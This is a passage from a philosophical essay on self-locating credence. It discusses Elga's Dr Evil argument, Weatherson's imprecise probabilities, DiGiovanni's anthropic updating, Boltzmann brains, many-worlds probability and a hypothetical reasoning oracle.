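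But a selfish copy wants to win and doesn't care about the other four, so she isn't trying to maximise any weighted sum. Adlam replies that she can't favour herself, because any bet she makes is also theirs. But she can still ask how likely she is to win if she bets on 10. Adlam answers that the copy has only one number, so the facts favour a credence of 1 in that number and 0 in the rest. A single coin toss also has only one result, yet 1/2 is a reasonable credence in heads because of how coins behave. The argument from betting therefore depends on the further claim that an intermediate credence can be right only if some process determines the outcome.

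### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga gives the best-known defence of a definite answer in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. They have created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil and is reading the same message. They will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

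Elga argues that Dr Evil should now have a credence of 1/2 in being Dup. This follows from a principle of indifference, which says that you should give equal credence to any two positions that are in the same possible world and feel exactly the same. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat as that your life is what it seems, which Elga calls absurd.

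To support the principle, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate then wake in identical states. Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have when he wakes:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
- It should still be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

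The last two claims give the same ratio between "heads and Al" and each tails possibility, so "tails and Al" must be as likely as "tails and the duplicate", at 45% each. The two heads possibilities then get 5% each, so Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

The last claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should keep a credence of 10% in heads.

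This holds only if Al would otherwise have divided his credence equally. Suppose he would have been 90% confident that he was Al. If he conditionalizes on the fact that only one of them woke, his credence in heads becomes:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 1/2

Anyone who doubts the principle of indifference therefore has equal reason to doubt Elga's claim about the coma. Elga can still say the claim is plausible in itself, but then the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't find it plausible.

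Adlam accepts the 10% in the coma variant, where only one person wakes in each possible world and the uncertainty is therefore superficial, but denies that this tells us anything about the case where both wake. That denial is harder to maintain in a version from one of Elga's footnotes, where both wake and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. Suppose Al is 90% confident of being Al and finds himself still awake after five minutes. Ordinary conditionalization raises his credence in heads to 50%. Adlam prefers rules that first settle how likely each world is and then divide the credence within it. Such a rule keeps his credence in heads at 10%, so his credence that he is Al drops from 90% to 10%. If he had started out indifferent, at 50%, ordinary conditionalization would have given him 10% both for heads and for being Al. Indifference therefore fits the usual rule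 for learning, which counts in its favour but doesn't prove that Al must adopt it.

### Treating copies alike without a number

A person can treat two possibilities alike without giving each a credence of 1/2. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability to a particular price of copper in twenty years, to use Keynes's example. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the question about copper. We can represent Al's state of mind by a range of probabilities, say from 0.2 to 0.8 for being Al and the same for being the duplicate.

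If Al then wakes in the coma variant, his credence in heads also spreads out, from exactly 10% to a range of about 3% to 31%. Weatherson compares this to a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to bet on, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. A roll of 2 used to have a clear probability of 1/6 for her, but now it is as uncertain as a win by horse 2.

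A range of probabilities is enough for a decision if every probability in it favors the same choice. Suppose Dr Evil loses 10 units of utility by surrendering if he really is Dr Evil, and 100 by refusing if he is Dup. He should surrender if his credence in being Dup is above 1/11. If his credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, he should therefore surrender. If it ranges from 0 to 1, it includes values on both sides of 1/11, and he needs a further rule to decide.

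Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to trouble with infinity. Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and gives them the serial numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If she thinks she is equally likely to have each number, her credence in each must be 0, although she is certain that she has one of them. Everyone is also immortal, and every fifty years Dr Evil wipes their memories and adds 1 to a count of the wipes. Only finitely many wipe counts are equal to or smaller than any given serial number, so if Morgan learned her serial number first, she would be certain that her wipe count was larger. By the same reasoning, if she learned her wipe count first, she would be certain that her serial number was larger.

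Even the possibility of infinitely many copies can make indifference conflict with a known chance. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise Dr Evil releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll, and rolls again for both. He continues, doubling the number each time, until he tortures a group. If the die never lands on 6, he brings everyone back and tortures them all. Odysseus knows the next roll has a 1/6 chance of a 6. But in the end there will be 1, 3, 7 or more people, and Dr Evil will have tortured more than half of them, so indifference seems to make torture more likely than not. Weatherson doesn't think these cases refute indifference, because some mathematicians accept probabilities that behave this way.

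Adlam's objection to indifference applies even to small numbers of copies. Any rule that assigns equal probabilities needs a list of possibilities. If we list the results of a die roll as "one" and "not one", we seem to get a probability of 1/2 for a one. We can choose a list for dice by studying how people throw them and checking the results, but copies could be counted by person or by kilogram, and no process could show which list is better. The philosopher David Builes replies that the principle of indifference already specifies the list, with one entry for each position. Adlam answers that we could also adopt a rule that all faces of a die are equally likely, and that rule would be wrong for a loaded die.

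The comparison with dice doesn't seem quite fair. "Which of the five copies am I?" has five possible answers, none of which is a weight in kilograms. A loaded die also has some feature that makes one face more likely, whereas Adlam holds that nothing could make one copy more likely than another. This gives Al a reason not to favour either possibility, but Weatherson's ranges are as consistent with that reason as a credence of 1/2 is. Indifference therefore seems to be a sensible default, but not a requirement of reason.

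### Beliefs that ignore the betting results

Briggs's bets guarantee a loss for a thirder who uses EDT, and some people infer that she should stop being a thirder. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post by Anthony DiGiovanni, rejects this inference. DiGiovanni holds that beliefs are basic to an agent, who works out how confident she is, checks her beliefs against principles for forming them, and then acts on them. Unless she has committed to refusing a bet, she has to decide by her current beliefs, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to consider worlds she thinks aren't real.

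DiGiovanni also points out that few people are certain which decision theory is right. If Beauty's credence in heads had to suit her decision theory, it would have to change whenever a philosophy paper changed her mind about decision theory. It might also have to change if she became more selfish, since the sure loss depends on whether she cares about her other waking self. This argument is persuasive because neither her reading nor her selfishness has anything to do with how the coin landed.

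Refusing to update can cost money too. In another of the post's examples, ten people close their eyes and God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives a red jacket to one of them at random. If it lands tails, he gives red jackets to all ten. Everyone in red can then accept a bet. With one choice of stakes, it wins $5 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Suppose you have a red jacket, keep a credence of 1/2 in heads, and consider only your own winnings. The bet then seems to be worth 1/2 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = $2. But before the toss, a policy of accepting it was worth 1/20 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = −$0.25 to you. If you update on the jacket, your credence in tails rises to 10/11 and you refuse the bet. Someone who judges beliefs by such results would have to update differently in different games.

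None of this shows which self-locating beliefs are correct. For that, DiGiovanni breaks down the probability of one's evidence in a given world:

P(my evidence) = P(I exist) × share of observers who have that evidence

If you would have existed in any world with observers, the result is SSA with a broad reference class. If you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers, the result is SIA. Either way, the second factor rests on the assumption that you are equally likely to be each observer, given that you exist. This indifference is broader than Elga's because it covers observers whose experiences differ from yours. DiGiovanni presents it as plausible, while Adlam would call it optional. They agree that bad betting results don't show that a credence is irrational, but they disagree about whether anything else could show this.

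The claim that beliefs are basic is also more convincing for beliefs about what the world is like than for beliefs about one's own location, since Dai's oracle can choose without self-locating beliefs.

In the comments on the post, Dai raised a different doubt. Agents often have reason to change themselves so that they no longer update. Dai suggested that most agents may eventually do this, and that it would be strange if almost nobody reasoned correctly. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because earlier versions of them made that choice, and that nobody has made it for people like us. Dai then asked why someone who decides to stop updating shouldn't go back to the probabilities he had at fifteen, since he would have stopped then if he had known about the idea. DiGiovanni didn't think it was a mistake to have kept learning since, but Dai considered the question unsettled.

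### Boltzmann brains

In some cosmological theories, particles occasionally come together by chance to form a brain that has false memories and lasts only a moment. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Suppose a theory implies that for every ordinary person with your evidence there are a thousand Boltzmann brains with the same evidence. If you accept the theory and the principle of indifference, your credence in being an ordinary person should be 1/1,001.

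Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues explain why this is awkward in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. If you are a Boltzmann brain, you have never read a real measurement, yet measurements were your reason to believe the theory. If you accept indifference, you must either reject a theory that normal scientific methods support or believe that you are massively hallucinating.

Adlam can avoid this dilemma because Adlam's view lets you give a low credence to being a Boltzmann brain. You also have a practical reason to bet that you aren't one, since Boltzmann brains don't last long enough to benefit from winning. Adlam treats the argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation the same way. Its defenders should say only that you should have a high credence in being simulated if you care equally about all your duplicates. But on this view, someone who accepts the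 cosmology and feels sure of being a Boltzmann brain would also be making no mistake, which is hard to believe.

Dogramaci and colleagues explore a middle course, in which you should give less credence to positions where you would be deceived. They multiply the probability of each such position by a discount factor between 0 and 1. This suits some common replies to scepticism. For example, you might say that you have to trust your own senses because you couldn't investigate anything otherwise, which is no reason to think your duplicates' senses are reliable. With a thousand Boltzmann brains, however, a factor of 1/10 still leaves the odds at 100 to 1 against your being the ordinary person. The factor would have to be below 1/1,000 for you to be more likely the ordinary person than a Boltzmann brain, and smaller still if there were more brains.

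The bias also has odd effects on ordinary beliefs. Suppose one person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and somebody then tosses a fair coin. After heads, a new person wakes on Tuesday in a white room under green light, and so is deceived about its colour. After tails, the new person wakes in a room that really is green. Under a biased version of SSA with a discount factor of 1/10, the credences are:

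| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20/44 | 11/44 |
| Tuesday | 2/44 | 11/44 |

Someone who learned that it was Monday would therefore have a credence of 20/31, or about 65%, that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads. A biased version of SIA avoids this result by allowing for the possibility that one doesn't exist, which is more likely after heads.

But this version also has a problem, because it lets you become more confident that the lighting is normal by looking at something you were certain to see. Before you open your eyes, you know you will see a wall that looks red, and you think there is a 1% chance that it is a white wall under trick lighting. Once you open them, the trick would deceive you, so the discount applies and your credence in the trick falls to about 0.1%. If Beauty is a thirder, her credence in heads also changes predictably, but only in a story with memory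 loss or duplication, whereas here nobody forgets anything.

Dogramaci and colleagues consider discounting a person's whole life if she is deceived at any point in it. She would then have no reason to change her credence when she opened her eyes, but the problem with future coin tosses would return. They also lack a satisfactory definition of deception. A woman who knowingly shines a red light on a white wall has an experience that doesn't match the wall, but she isn't deceived. They can't define the deceived as people whose rational beliefs are mostly false, because the theory is supposed to determine which beliefs are rational. They don't choose between indifference and bias, and their results suggest that both have significant drawbacks.

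### Probability in many-worlds quantum theory

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in a separate branch of reality. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that this is the only way to make sense of our best current physics. Small quantum events constantly grow into human-scale differences, so almost everything that could happen does happen in some branch. The belief that a cat survived is then a belief about which branch one is in. Wallace thinks nearly all our beliefs are of this kind, apart from those about fundamental physics.

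If Wallace is right and the uncertainty is pure, Adlam's argument would apply to nearly everything we believe. One could take that as a reason to reject either the argument or the many-worlds interpretation. Adlam is wary of using the interpretation to test theories. Suppose one version of the interpretation gives a result a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Both imply that somebody sees the result, so by Adlam's reasoning, seeing it yourself shouldn't make you favour either version. The same reasoning seems to undermine Bostrom's example of the background radiation, if the universe is so large that somebody gets every possible reading.

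Elga's principle doesn't transfer easily to branches. Wallace says there is no fact about how many branches there are, because a description with 100 branches can be refined into one with 10,000. Physicists get probabilities from a branch's weight, the squared size of a quantity called its amplitude, rather than from the number of branches.

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue that a rational person must use these weights. They consider the time between a measurement splitting the world and the experimenter seeing the result. In one of their examples, a device measures Alice's particle, which goes up in one branch and down in another of equal weight. In the up branch, a second device then measures Bob's particle and splits that branch in two. Alice hasn't yet looked at either result. If she counts branches,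 her credence that her particle went up rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the second device operates, whereas it stays at 1/2 if she uses weights.

Sebens and Carroll start from the principle that changes elsewhere shouldn't affect your credences about the system in front of you. Suppose there are two branches of equal weight. One display shows a heart in the first branch and a diamond in the second, and another shows a club in the first and a spade in the second. Now imagine that the second display had been wired with its symbols swapped. By the principle, your credence that the first display shows a heart should be the same with either wiring, and so should your credence that the second shows a spade. With the swapped wiring, the heart and the spade are in the same branch, so they must have the same credence. They must therefore also have the same credence with the original wiring, where they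 are in different branches, so each branch gets 1/2. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal weights.

Adlam objects that a symmetry should guide our credences only if it belongs to a process that determines the outcome, and no process puts an observer in one branch instead of another. But Sebens and Carroll need only the premise that rewiring a distant display gives you no reason to change your mind about a nearby one, which doesn't depend on such a process. Adlam has to allow that you could rationally change your mind anyway. That wouldn't violate the laws of probability, but it would be a strange way to reason.

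### A scientist without experiences

Suppose Dai's oracle also does science. Elga's principle is about states that feel the same, so it doesn't apply to a machine that feels nothing. We can adapt it by requiring identical records and inputs instead. The same problems then arise, since chance could assemble a computer with the oracle's exact records. When the oracle makes a decision, it can disregard such computers without believing that it isn't one of them, because they fall apart before their answers have any effect.

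For quantum bets, the oracle's designers also have to specify in its goal how much each branch counts. The oracle's formula has a weight for each possible world, but in the many-worlds interpretation all the branches are in one world. Suppose a bet gains $1 in a branch of weight 0.9 and loses $2 in a branch of weight 0.1. If the oracle weights the branches, the bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. If it adds up the money without weighting the branches, the bet loses $1.

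Someone might also ask the oracle how probable a theory is. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one implies three machines with the oracle's records while the other implies one. If the oracle's designers use the logarithmic score from Dai's urn and add up the scores of all the machines, the best answer is 3/4 for the theory with more machines. If they score each world once, the best answer is 1/2. The oracle could avoid this choice by reporting the weights and the numbers of machines separately, which would be a complete answer about the two theories without any self-locating credence.

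Predictions are harder. The oracle may work out that 90% of the machines with its records will next measure 2.7 kelvin. That fact about the world doesn't imply that the oracle should be 90% confident of getting that reading itself, unless it also has indifference or some other way of weighting the machines. It needs something similar to count a reading of 2.7 kelvin against a theory on which only a few machines get that reading. If the universe is so small that another machine is unlikely to have the same records, the oracle can instead use Neal's rule, which needs no such weighting.
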